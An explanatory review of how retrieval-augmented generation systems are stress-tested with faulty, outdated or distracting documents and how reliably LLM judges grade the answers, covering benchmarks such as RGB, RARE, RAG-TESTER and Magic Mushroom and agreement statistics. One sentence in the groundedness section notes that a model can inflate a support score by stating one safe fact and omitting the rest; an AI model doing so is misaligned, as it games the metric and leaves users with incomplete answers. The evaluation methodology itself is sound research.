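# Stress-testing retrieval-augmented generation, and how far language models can be trusted to grade it

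## What a stress test measures and what a judge has to decide

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method for answering questions with a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. A search first finds relevant documents, and the model then answers from them. Developers use RAG because a model's training doesn't cover later information or private files, such as a company's contracts. The answers can only be as good as the documents, which are often poor. *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) lists data-entry mistakes, conflicting versions of the same file, errors from scanned text and outdated pages.

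A stress test introduces faults like these on purpose and measures how much the answers get worse. Evaluators then have to grade the answers, often thousands of them, and mostly give that job to a second language model, known as an LLM judge. A reported failure rate therefore depends on both the model under test and the judge.

### One question through the pipeline

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's assistant how long she has to return a pair of shoes. The true answer is 30 days.

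*Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) describes an indexing stage that takes place before any question is asked. In this stage, the system splits each document into short passages, or chunks, and converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question comes in, the system converts it the same way, and the retriever fetches the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's, up to a fixed number k. Many systems add a reranker, a second model that reorders these top-k chunks and discards the lowest-ranked ones. The remaining chunks go into a prompt with the question, and a language model, the reader, writes the answer.

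Yang and colleagues put this in notation. For a query q and a knowledge base K, the retriever R returns documents D = R(q, K), and the model M produces an answer a = M(q, D). The model also has knowledge from its training, so it could have given an answer without the documents, called its closed-book answer. Every RAG answer reflects a balance between that prior knowledge and the documents. They call this arbitration, using the term to describe behaviour without making any claim about what happens inside the model.

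A system can go wrong at each step of answering the question about the shoes, and the resulting errors look much alike to the customer. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a pipeline of the kind companies use and catalogued 16 types of error in it. In one case, the chunking had cut off the sentence about a holiday company's new online booking platform, so the reader replied that the platform was "not specified". In another, a passage about Pacific typhoons used "the country" where the question used "the Philippines", and the retriever scored it too low to fetch. In a third, the question was which of two defendants received the longer sentence. The retriever found both sentences, but the reranker dropped the chunk containing the eight-year sentence, and the reader named the defendant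 who had received four years.

To locate the fault, an evaluator needs to know whether the system retrieved the right document. Searching the retrieved text for the answer is a poor check. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that short answers such as "South" or "5,000" appear in many unrelated passages. The better check is whether the system retrieved a gold document, which the test set marks in advance as containing the answer.

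*Unraveling and Mitigating Retriever Inconsistencies in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) formally defines three kinds of failure. A retriever error occurs when the returned document lacks the true answer, a hallucination error when the reader's answer appears nowhere in the document, and an extraction error when the reader picks the wrong part of a good document. If a page gives a false figure instead of the true answer, the failure counts as a retriever error, even if the search found the same page any shop employee would have opened. Leung and colleagues leave faults in the documents themselves out of their catalogue.

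### Correct, grounded, or neither

Suppose next that the shop's returns page is wrong because it still gives the old limit of 60 days, which the shop has since shortened. The retriever correctly ranks the page first, and the reader answers, "You have 60 days to return the shoes."

The answer is false, but the document supports it, so evaluators score correctness and groundedness separately. Correctness is whether the answer is true, which in practice usually means whether it matches the evaluator's reference answer (here, 30 days). Groundedness, which many papers call faithfulness, is whether the supplied documents support the answer, true or not. The 60-day answer is grounded but incorrect. If the reader had ignored the page and replied "30 days" from memory, its answer would have been correct but ungrounded.

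Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, test support by putting "According to" and the source in front of a statement and asking whether an ordinary listener would accept the result. "According to the returns page, customers have 60 days" passes. They make no judgement about factuality and leave the quality of the source to a separate measure. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, use a model to break the answer into separate statements and check each one against the documents. The score is the fraction of statements that are supported. If the reader had added that returns are free, and the page had nothing about postage, the answer would score one half.

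Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use "faithfulness" in a stricter sense than groundedness. Groundedness requires only that the document support the statement, while faithfulness in their sense also requires the document to have caused it. A model that learned the capital of Germany in training can write "Berlin" from memory and attach a citation that happens to agree, which makes the statement grounded but not faithful. They estimate that up to 57% of the citations they examined were of this kind.

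A poor answer can still score high on groundedness. *WinSyn* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested two search agents on simulated company email, with GPT-5.4 as judge. Across four datasets, groundedness was between 0.88 and 0.93, while completeness, which measures how much of the key information in the reference answer is covered, was between 0.41 and 0.67. Caution alone can produce such a gap, because a model can maximise a support score by stating one safe fact and omitting everything else (*Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, 2026).

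Declining to answer, or abstention, needs its own category. If the retriever returns only pages on delivery and shoe care, the best reply is that the documents do not answer the question. Whether an abstention deserves credit depends on whether the retrieved documents together contained enough information to answer, a condition called sufficient context. Not all benchmarks make this distinction. According to *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026), the question-answering benchmark CRAG gives every missing answer the same score of zero, even if the system had retrieved a page with the answer on it. Some replies decline and then answer anyway, which *MARO* (2026) treats as partial abstention.

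| Documents supplied | In the example | Right behaviour | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | The current returns page, 30 days | Answer "30 days" from the page | Declining, or answering from memory |
| Good, with irrelevant ones added | The current page plus pages on gift cards and exchanges | Ignore the extra pages and answer "30 days" | Taking a figure from the wrong page |
| Wrong | The outdated page, 60 days | Answer "30 days" if there is reason to reject the page; otherwise attribute the figure to the page | Repeating "60 days" as fact |
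| Missing | Only pages on delivery and shoe care | Abstain | Inventing a limit |

The row for wrong documents is the hardest to set expectations for. A reader who has only the outdated page and knows nothing else about the shop cannot detect the error, and under an instruction to answer only from the documents, "60 days" is the compliant reply. Expectations are easier to set when the documents disagree. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) sorts 458 questions, each with up to ten retrieved documents, by the response each one requires. For 161 of them the documents do not conflict, and the model should answer. For the rest, it should ignore an easily spotted falsehood, take the newest answer where an older one has expired, and abstain where there is no single agreed answer. Half of the 458 questions call for abstention, some of them only because the sources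 supply complementary information. That label is debatable, since a useful reply might report both parts.

### From matching strings to prompting a judge

The simplest way to grade correctness is exact match. In the version used as a baseline in *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), a response passes only if it is identical, ignoring capitalization, to one of the reference answers. If the only reference answer is "30 days", then "Thirty days" and "You have 30 days from delivery" both fail. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) lists synonyms, paraphrases, word order, format and level of detail among the things exact match cannot handle. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) compared string matching with grading by hand and found that it severely underestimated the models' accuracy, and that most exact-match failures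 came from variations in form. A looser rule passes any response that contains a reference answer. It accepts "You have 30 days from delivery", but it also accepts a wrong answer such as "The limit used to be 30 days and is now 60."

Yang and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions so that no judge's errors would affect the score. They add that their findings may not transfer directly to open-ended answers, which are what most RAG users get.

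An LLM judge receives instructions, the question, the answer and whatever else the evaluator supplies, and returns a verdict. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) includes the grading prompt for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The prompt allows three verdicts: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Much of it consists of examples. If the reference answer is 120k, the judge should accept 124k and 115k, which round to 120k, and reject 113k. "Malia" alone is incorrect where the reference names both Obama daughters, and "I don't know" is not attempted. A much shorter prompt in *Cortex* (2026) counts incomplete answers as incorrect and vague ones as not attempted. Such definitions affect the score. If the reader tells the customer she has "about a month", a judge could defend any of the three verdicts.

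The judge can grade one answer at a time (pointwise) or choose between two (pairwise). Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, recommend pairwise comparison when differences are subtle, but warn that the two formats can disagree. A judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then fail to prefer the first when comparing them directly. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. Pointwise grading suits stress tests better because they measure a failure rate, and choosing the better of two answers doesn't show whether either one is false.

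A judge can give its verdict as a number or as a yes or no. In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found scales of 1 to 3, 1 to 5, 1 to 10 and 0 to 100 in use, alongside yes/no questions such as whether an article supports a sentence. Es and colleagues tried several formats with one GPT-3.5 model on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages, where people had picked the more grounded of two answers. The model's pick matched theirs 95% of the time when it checked each statement with a yes or no, 72% when it scored answers from 0 to 10, and 54% when it chose directly between the two answers. The set is small and the model is old, so the ordering may not hold for current judges.

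Whether a judge should pass the 60-day answer depends on which texts it receives. Sutradhar and colleagues gave their judge the reference answer when it graded factual soundness, and the retrieved documents but no reference when it graded groundedness. A judge that sees the reference should fail "60 days", while one that sees only the returns page should pass it, and both verdicts would be right. Evaluators call judging reference-based or reference-free depending on whether the judge has a known correct answer. A judge that must assess correctness with neither a reference nor documents has to rely on its training, and Li and colleagues note that this works badly where the model lacks the relevant knowledge. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models matching free-form responses to a reference were significantly more accurate graders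 than models judging without one. But references can also be wrong, since an outdated returns page can mislead the person who writes the answer key as easily as it misleads the reader.

### Measuring agreement with people

A judge can misread a reference, pass an incomplete answer or favour its own model's text (self-preference bias), so evaluators have people grade a sample of the same answers and compare the verdicts. Take 100 answers that a human and a judge have both graded:

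| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human passes** | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| **Human fails** | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two agree on 85 answers, a raw agreement of 85%. Much of that would have arisen without any skill on the judge's part. If both graders handed out passes at random, the human at a rate of 85% and the judge at 90%, they would both pass 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5% of the answers and both fail 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5%. Chance agreement is therefore 78%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the graders cover. With p_o for observed agreement and p_e for chance agreement, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) gives the formula as:

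κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.32

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Kappa is low here because the judge passed 10 of the 15 answers the human failed, and a stress test is meant to count failed answers. If the same 15 disagreements had occurred among answers of more mixed quality, with the human and the judge both passing 45 and both failing 40, raw agreement would still be 85% but kappa would be 0.70.

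Conventions for reading kappa vary. *Replacing Judges with Juries* treats values above 0.8 as strong and above 0.6 as moderate. The human graders in *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reached 0.801 with one another, which is a useful ceiling. Kappa can be very low when nearly all answers get the same label. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models labelled nearly every answer "false" in one category. Their percentage agreement was high but their kappa was low, because they did not agree on which few answers deserved the other label. Thakur and colleagues replaced kappa on theoretical grounds with Scott's pi, which computes chance agreement from the two graders' pooled pass rate. In the example above, pi comes to 0.31, so the change hardly matters.

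Sometimes an evaluator only wants to know which system is best. Kendall's tau compares two rankings by checking whether they put each pair of items in the same order. Suppose people give four systems pass rates of 90, 80, 70 and 60%, and the judge gives them 95, 84, 86 and 75%. The judge has swapped the second and third systems, so five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, and tau is (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67. Tau ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

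If the judge had given the third system 80% instead of 86%, tau would be a perfect 1, even though every pass rate would still be between 4 and 15 points too high. Thakur and colleagues found a similar pattern in practice. On trivia questions, simply checking whether the response contained the reference answer ranked nine models almost exactly as people did, despite mediocre agreement with people on single answers.

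A good ranking is therefore weak evidence that a judge can be trusted with a stress test, which measures how much a system's score drops when its documents are bad. Suppose people pass 90% of a system's answers when the documents are good and 60% when they are wrong, a drop of 30 points. A judge that is lenient towards false answers that the documents support might pass 92% and 80%, a drop of only 12 points. If the judge is equally lenient with every system, this error does not lower tau.

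## Setting up the test: failures, controls and paired comparisons

An evaluator can measure how much bad documents lower a system's score by asking the same questions several times and changing only what the reader receives. The order matters because each run helps the evaluator interpret the next.

| Run | What the reader receives | What the run rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | The question alone | Crediting the documents with answers the model already knew |
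| Clean | The question and its gold document | Blaming an injected failure for questions the reader cannot answer anyway |
| Clean, repeated | The same again | Mistaking random variation for an effect |
| One failure at a time | The clean documents with a single change | Other faults as the cause of a wrong answer |
| Realistic mixture | Whatever a real search returns | Conclusions that hold only for isolated faults |

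### Questions and controls

The evaluator first fixes the set of questions. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* used the same 500 questions in all 56 of its runs and checked whether each answer was still intact after the source text was split into chunks. With chunks of 80 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), 23 answers were lost before any search, because the system had split them between chunks or discarded the short leftover text that contained them. With chunks of 140 tokens, only 3 were lost. An evaluator who skips this check will blame the retriever or the reader for failures caused by chunking.

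The closed-book run comes next, to check which questions the model can answer without documents. If the shoe shop is well known, the model may have learned its 30-day limit in training. It can then answer "30 days" whatever the documents contain, and so appear to handle bad documents well. Discarding such questions isolates the use of documents, but it also removes every case where a document contradicts what the model learned in training. Reporting results separately for questions the model can and can't answer closed-book keeps both kinds of evidence. *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) takes its questions from recent news in an attempt to avoid the problem. *PRGB Benchmark* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses placeholders to separate what the model learned in training from what the documents supply. The closed-book score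 is also the baseline that retrieval has to beat. As *RAGGED* points out, too much retrieved text, or irrelevant text, can make answers worse.

In the clean run, the reader gets the gold document. If it still gets a question wrong, a wrong answer to the same question in the run with an injected failure is no evidence that the failure did harm. A second clean run shows how many answers change by chance.

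Injecting a failure can easily change two things at once. Adding distractors, for instance, also lengthens the prompt. In *A Systems-Level Analysis*, the retriever found the right source for 78% of questions when it returned three chunks and 83% when it returned five, but exact-match accuracy fell from 48% to 37%. The average prompt had grown from 341 to 470 tokens, and the reader's input was limited to 512, so truncation may have removed evidence from some prompts. The reader was also a small, old model, and current models may lose much less accuracy.

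The noise runs in the same paper kept the number of chunks fixed. Each retrieved chunk had a 10, 20 or 30% chance of being swapped for a random one. This controls for length, but a swap can remove the gold chunk. At the 20% setting, a question with one gold chunk loses it a fifth of the time, so the run combines the effects of distraction and missing answers. Swapping only the other chunks would separate the two.

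Faults can also enter through the question. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (Perçin, Su and colleagues) examines how sensitive the components of a pipeline are to changes in the query. In a real system these faults combine. For example, a misspelled question may lead the retriever to an outdated page, which the reader model then uses in its answer. The mixture run estimates how often users would get a wrong answer, and the single-failure runs help explain why.

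### Four ways to obtain a failure

**Editing documents** gives the most control. *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2024) replaces the correct answer in a passage with a wrong one of the same kind. In the shop's case, "30 days" becomes "60 days" and every other word stays the same, so any change in the reader's answer comes from that edit. Yang and colleagues corrupt the knowledge base itself.

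Evaluators often have a language model do the editing, and a single model can repeat the same habits of phrasing, sentence length and layout in everything it writes. If that model has edited only the false documents, a reader might reject or prefer them for their style, and the test would no longer measure how the reader handles false information. To guard against this, evaluators can have the same model reword the clean documents without changing any facts. They can also repeat the test with a second editing model and see whether the drop is similar.

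**Deleting the gold document** is simple and suits tests of abstention, but other documents may also contain the answer. In describing their *RARE* framework (unrelated to the benchmark of the same name below), Cho and Lee note that financial reports, legal codes and patents repeat much of the same information. If the shop's page on exchanges also mentions 30 days, the reader can still find the answer after the returns page is deleted. An evaluator who expects the reader to abstain will then mark a correct answer as a failure.

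**Replaying a real retriever's mistakes** is more realistic. *Enhancing Noise Robustness* retrieves ten Wikipedia passages for each question and uses the most relevant non-gold passage as a distractor. However, these mistakes come from one retriever, and a newer one may make different ones.

**Collecting naturally occurring bad sources**, such as outdated pages, is the most realistic method but offers the least control. A real page may be outdated, badly formatted and ambiguous at once, and it has no clean version for comparison. The evaluator can make one by correcting the error and leaving the rest of the page unchanged.

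There is some evidence that realism matters. In *RAG-TESTER*, Maiztegui, Ayerdi and colleagues (2026) ran the same automated test on 30 PDFs written by GPT-5 Nano and 30 real ones from the internet. The real files produced 13,450 flagged failures, 64% more than the 8,183 from the generated ones, and produced more in every configuration. But the two sets also differed in subject and in the questions asked, so the gap can't be attributed to realism alone. The real files were also not chosen for containing errors. A reasonable compromise is to use edited documents to establish what causes a failure and replayed or natural ones to estimate how common it is.

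### RGB and its four abilities

Chen and colleagues built an early version of such a test, the Retrieval-Augmented Generation Benchmark (RGB), in 2023. It measures four abilities:

- Noise robustness is finding the answer among documents on the same topic that don't contain it, such as reports on the 2021 Nobel Prize in Literature when the question is about 2022.
- Negative rejection is declining to answer when none of the documents contain the answer.
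- Information integration is combining facts from several documents, for example to name the most valuable players of two Super Bowls.
- Counterfactual robustness is noticing an error in the documents about something the model already knows, after a warning in the prompt that the documents may contain errors.

The researchers used ChatGPT to draft RGB's questions and answers from news articles, then checked them by hand. They collected web pages through Google and sorted the text by whether it contained the answer. RGB has 600 base questions, plus 200 for integration and 200 for counterfactual robustness. Half of the questions are in English and half are in Chinese.

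On the English questions, ChatGPT's accuracy was 96% with no noisy documents, 90% when 60% of the documents were noise and 76% when 80% were. ChatGLM2-6B, a much smaller model, fell from 91% to 57% over the same range. Chen and colleagues also found that models often answered when they should have declined, and tended to base answers on false documents rather than on what they had learned in training, despite the warning.

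These results describe models from 2023. The test used recent news so that the answers would not be in the models' training data, but developers have since trained new models on that news. A current model therefore needs a closed-book run first, without the documents, to check whether it already knows the answers. The scoring also counts a refusal as a failure unless the model uses one prescribed sentence. The noise ratio is ambiguous, because it can rise with more useless documents or with fewer useful ones, and these are different failures.

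### RARE: robustness that depends on prior knowledge

In *RARE*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) automated question writing and built the closed-book run into the score. The latest version of their dataset has 48,295 questions on 527 documents: 199 company filings, 114 economic surveys and 214 policy reports.

They first split the documents into chunks of roughly 600 tokens, keeping tables whole. GPT-4.1 then extracted facts as triplets of two things and the relation between them, such as "Luxembourg – implemented – free public transport", along with the sentence each came from. Together, the triplets form a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. Simple questions use a single link, while multi-hop questions use two or more and need several chunks. For example, one triplet records that a fuel-tax plan would reduce reliance on combustion-engine cars, and another that this reliance drives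 transport emissions. They were combined into a question about which tax plan would cut the main driver of transport emissions, so the reader has to identify that driver before it can find the tax. A second model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated the questions for quality.

Zeng and colleagues then changed the inputs in three places:

- In the query, they introduced typing errors, swapped words for similar ones, altered the grammar or added an irrelevant detail.
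- In the gold document, they either deleted the sentence containing the answer or had GPT-4.1 translate the text into French and back, which changes the wording but should keep the answer.
- For retrieval, they supplied the top three chunks found by each of three embedding models.

The right response depends on the closed-book answer. If the reader can answer without documents, it must answer correctly whatever documents it gets. If it can't, it must answer correctly when the documents contain the answer and otherwise reply "no such info". A function f returns 1 when the reader meets this rule and 0 when it does not. With g(q, d) for the reader's answer to query q given document d, and a for the reference answer, the overall score is the average over every combination of queries Q and documents D, including the originals:

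Overall robustness = (1 / (|Q| × |D|)) × Σ f(g(q, d), a)

The other scores hold one input fixed. Query robustness keeps the gold document d_gt and averages over the changed queries Q′. Document robustness keeps the original query and averages over the changed documents D′. Retrieval robustness also keeps the original query and averages over the retrieved sets D_ret:

Query robustness = (1 / |Q′|) × Σ f(g(q′, d_gt), a)

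Document robustness = (1 / |D′|) × Σ f(g(q, d′), a)

Retrieval robustness = (1 / |D_ret|) × Σ f(g(q, d_i), a)

The experiments used 6,000 of the questions. Simple string matching graded the answers first, and Claude 3 Haiku judged those that didn't match.

| Reader | Retrieval | Document | Query | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-90B | 0.820 | 0.771 | 0.691 | 0.782 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.389 | 0.254 | 0.280 | 0.318 |
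| GPT-4.1 | 0.654 | 0.668 | 0.761 | 0.675 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.531 | 0.651 | 0.613 | 0.589 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.598 | 0.701 | 0.732 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.667 | 0.721 | 0.714 | 0.698 |

Larger models usually did better, but Qwen3-32B scored below Qwen3-8B, and document robustness barely improved from GPT-4.1-nano to GPT-4.1. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to larger models answering more often when the document lacks the answer, while some smaller models decline to answer. An early version of the paper said documents were every model's weakest point. In the revised results, retrieval robustness is the lowest of the three component scores for seven of the ten models.

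The scoring rule may contribute to the pattern. The prompt requires the reader to answer strictly from the documents and to return "no such info" when they don't contain the answer. A reader that could answer correctly from its training but follows this instruction breaks the robustness rule, which requires a correct answer. Larger models tend to be able to answer more questions from training, so this conflict arises more often with them.

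Averaging also hides how a reader fails. Suppose readers are asked a question they can't answer from memory, once with a document that still contains the answer and once with a document that no longer does. A reader that always declines is right only on the second document. A reader that answers correctly from the first but invents an answer for the second is right only on the first. Both score 0.5, though one is unhelpful and the other misleads its users. Separate scores for each condition would show the difference.

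### RAG-TESTER: what a failure count is worth

Maiztegui and colleagues automated the whole process, including the grading. GPT-4.1 Nano wrote questions about the 60 PDFs, favouring hard-to-read passages and parts of the document that other questions had missed. Some questions were about information the document didn't contain. The researchers put the resulting 3,000 questions to 24 combinations of reader and embedding model, for a total of 72,000 runs. GPT-4.1 Nano also served as judge and flagged 21,633 answers (30%) as failures. The best combination failed 16.9% of the time.

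To check the judge, the researchers sampled 382 flagged failures from both RAG-TESTER and a simpler baseline, and had four larger models vote on each. The models confirmed 302 and rejected 74. The researchers reviewed the remaining six by hand and counted them as real. The precision, or share of flagged failures that are real, is therefore 308 / 382 = 80.6%.

If that figure holds for RAG-TESTER's own flags, about 17,400 of the 21,633 are real failures and 4,200 are false alarms, so the failure rate falls from 30% to 24%. Sampling error alone means the number of real failures could be anywhere from roughly 16,600 to 18,300. But precision covers only the flagged answers, and nobody checked the 50,367 that the judge passed. If more than 8.3% of those were failures, the missed failures would outnumber the false alarms and the original count would be too low. Some misses are likely because an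 answer rated only "partially" satisfactory on all five criteria still passes.

The same uncertainty affects the comparison with the baseline, which produced 20,293 flagged failures, 1,340 fewer than RAG-TESTER. That gap is smaller than the estimated number of false alarms. If the judge's precision were about five percentage points higher on the baseline's answers than on RAG-TESTER's, the two methods would have found the same number of real failures.

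Some published examples raise doubts about what counts as a failure. In one, the question was about the main functions of the human respiratory system, but the retrieved text was about flood protection. The reader answered correctly from memory, and RAG-TESTER counted this as a failure because the expected reply was that there was not enough information. Under RARE's rule, a model that could already answer without the retrieved text would have passed. Another question, about the "key financial figures" of conservation work in New Mexico, was too loosely worded to have only one defensible answer. The reader gave amounts from the retrieved text, but the reference answer contained different amounts from another passage.

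### Comparing answers to the same question

Suppose an evaluator asks 200 questions with clean documents and again with distractors added. The reader gets 180 right in the clean run and 166 right in the second, so accuracy falls by 7 points, from 90% to 83%. Because the questions are the same, the evaluator can also see what happened to each one:

| | Right with distractors | Wrong with distractors | Total |
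|---|---|---|---|
| **Right with clean documents** | 160 | 20 | 180 |
| **Wrong with clean documents** | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| **Total** | 166 | 34 | 200 |

The reader lost 20 correct answers and gained 6. The same 7-point drop could have come from 14 losses and no gains, which would point to a steady harmful effect, or from 34 losses and 20 gains, which would suggest that many answers were changing for other reasons. We can't tell these cases apart from the totals alone, because they would be 180 and 166 in each case.

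McNemar's test uses only the 26 answers that changed. If distractors made no difference, each change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. With b for losses and c for gains, the test statistic is:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (20 − 6)² / 26 ≈ 7.5

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006. With so few changes, it is safer to use an exact test, which treats each change as a coin toss. That gives a p-value of about 0.009, so a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 110 tests. For 14 losses and no gains, the exact p-value would be about 0.0001, and for 34 losses and 20 gains, about 0.08. A test that treats the two runs as separate sets of 200 questions gives 0.04 in every case, because it ignores the pairing.

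Pairing also narrows the 95% confidence interval for the drop, which is about 2 to 12 points with pairing and 0.3 to 14 without it. The evaluator can be fairly confident that distractors do harm but not about how much, because the interval is still wide.

The number of questions needed depends on the drop the evaluator wants to detect, δ, and on the share of answers that change in either direction, ψ. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number is:

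n ≈ (1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − δ²))² / δ²

In the example, ψ is 0.13 and δ is 0.07, so the test needs about 206 questions. With two separate sets of questions, each set would need about 370. Detecting a drop of 3 points with the same share of changed answers would take about 1,130 questions, so a test with 200 can easily miss a small effect.

Running many variants of each question does not solve this. Zeng and colleagues compare models with tests that ignore pairing and report a z-score of 125 for the gap between Llama-3.2-90B and GPT-4.1-nano. A gap of 0.193 can only give a score that high if the test treats about 180,000 answers per model as independent, or 30 for each of the 6,000 questions. Thirty versions of one question tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide much less information than thirty different questions. The gap is large enough to remain significant under a stricter test,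 but the difference of 0.011 between GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B may not be. An evaluator with several variants per question can average each model's scores across the variants, then compare the models question by question.

The changed answers are also the best place to look for grading errors. In the example, a person would have to read 26 pairs of answers to find out whether the distractors misled the reader or the judge graded two equivalent answers differently. This check misses cases where the judge made the same mistake in both runs, so the evaluator should also read a sample of the 174 unchanged pairs.

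## Injecting irrelevant and distracting documents

The mildest failure an evaluator can inject is a document that doesn't help answer the question. The evaluator keeps the shop's returns page in the prompt and adds pages that don't give the time limit for returning shoes. One could be about the history of mobile phones, and another could say that customers must return electrical goods within 14 days. The page on electrical goods is far more likely to cause a wrong answer, because it contains a plausible figure next to words from the question.

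### From random text to near misses

Random text is the easiest to obtain. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) sampled from 21 million Wikipedia passages, and also tried Reddit posts and sentences made of random words. For distractors, they used a retriever's highest-scoring passages that lacked the answer. For a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse, a distractor might describe his wife Joséphine's horse. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, answered 56% of questions correctly when given only the gold document, which contains the answer. Adding one random passage before the gold document lowered that to 49%, while adding one distractor lowered it to 43% and ten lowered it to 37%.

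Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, replaced the two categories with a score. They show a model the question q and a single irrelevant passage p, and tell it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that it answers anyway:

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

A correct answer from memory also raises this score, so they use it mainly to compare passages for the same question. They obtained passages in three ways:

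- An ordinary retriever supplied its top irrelevant passage, with or without a reranker.
- An "answer-skewed" retriever subtracted the embedding of the answer from that of the question, to find text close to the question but far from the answer.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote passages that covered a related topic, described a hypothetical case, denied a wrong answer or offered one tentatively.

Irrelevant passages were more distracting when the retriever ranked them higher, and reranking made the top five even more distracting. An irrelevant passage reaches the top because it looks like an answer, which can also mislead the model reading it. A better retriever may therefore return fewer irrelevant passages but more harmful ones. The retriever with reranking was the best single source of distractors, but for about 48% of questions another method found a more distracting passage.

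Amiraz and colleagues then gave seven models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the passages alongside the gold document. Passages scoring below 0.2 reduced accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, and those scoring above 0.8 reduced it by 5.9 to 11.5 points, with the largest model losing 5.9. Different models ranked passages similarly, but their scores for the same passage could differ widely. One passage described the idea that a Willie Nelson song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a "misconception". It scored 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B, which gave that film as its answer, and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. Testers should therefore score distractors on the model they are testing.

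A distractor can also be true. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) wrote 959 multiple-choice questions and paired each with a true statement about the wrong year, place or namesake, such as California's minimum wage in 2016 when the question is about 2015. They tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, counting only the questions each model could answer correctly without documents. When given only the distracting statement, the models switched to its answer 29.3% of the time on average. OLMo-2-13B did so 72.8% of the time, while the other five averaged 20.6%. When the models also received the statement supporting the correct answer, the overall rate fell to 0.9%.

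That is much less harm than Amiraz and colleagues found when a distracting passage sat beside a gold document, probably because the studies were designed differently. Each statement in *MisleadQA* is a single claim that spells out its date, place or subject, and nobody selected the statements for their effect on a model. Real passages are longer and often don't state the year. Even with these cues, the models recognised only 62% of the out-of-scope statements as inapplicable when asked directly, and they still chose the misleading answer for 20% of the questions where they had recognised that the statement didn't apply.

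### The four noise types of Magic Mushroom

*Magic Mushroom* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test set that lets evaluators mix different kinds of noise in chosen proportions. The names of these kinds can mislead, because "distracting noise" means a gold document with the answer falsified, while "inconsequential noise" is closest to what most papers call a distractor.

| Name in *Magic Mushroom* | How they made it | In the shoe example |
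|---|---|---|
| Distracting | GPT-4 replaced the key facts in the gold document with false ones | The returns page, edited to 60 days |
| Low quality | They took related passages and added false details, or chose ones with little content or broken formatting | A garbled page on delivery |
| Inconsequential | They took true passages from around the gold document that don't give the answer | The section on gift receipts |
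| Irrelevant | They took a passage belonging to another question | A page on mobile phones |

The set has 7,468 questions that need one fact and 3,925 that need several. Each question comes with ten reworded versions of the gold document, ten falsified ones and seven documents of each other type. In the main experiment, every prompt contained ten documents, and the researchers varied the share of noise. GPT-4 graded the answers against a reference, with partial credit. These are the scores on the single-fact questions:

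| Reader | No documents | 0% noise | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 84.1 | 73.9 | 59.9 | 44.9 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.8 | 81.9 | 75.0 | 68.3 | 58.8 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.2 | 84.3 | 79.8 | 74.2 | 52.2 | 14.2 |

All three models did much worse when given only noise documents than when given none. Qwen did worse partly because it declined to answer 45% of the questions.

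Zhang and colleagues describe a collapse in performance once noise passes 50%. The composition of the prompts may explain it. About 10 in every 31 noise documents were falsified, so at 50% noise a prompt had five gold documents and on average 1.6 falsified ones. At 70% it had three gold and 2.3 falsified, and at 90% one gold and 2.9 falsified. On average, then, falsified documents began to outnumber gold ones somewhere between 70% and 90%. The steepest fall came between 90% and 100%, when the last gold document disappeared. When the researchers left out falsified documents and added one type of noise at a time, severe losses began only at about 90%, and irrelevant documents did the least harm.

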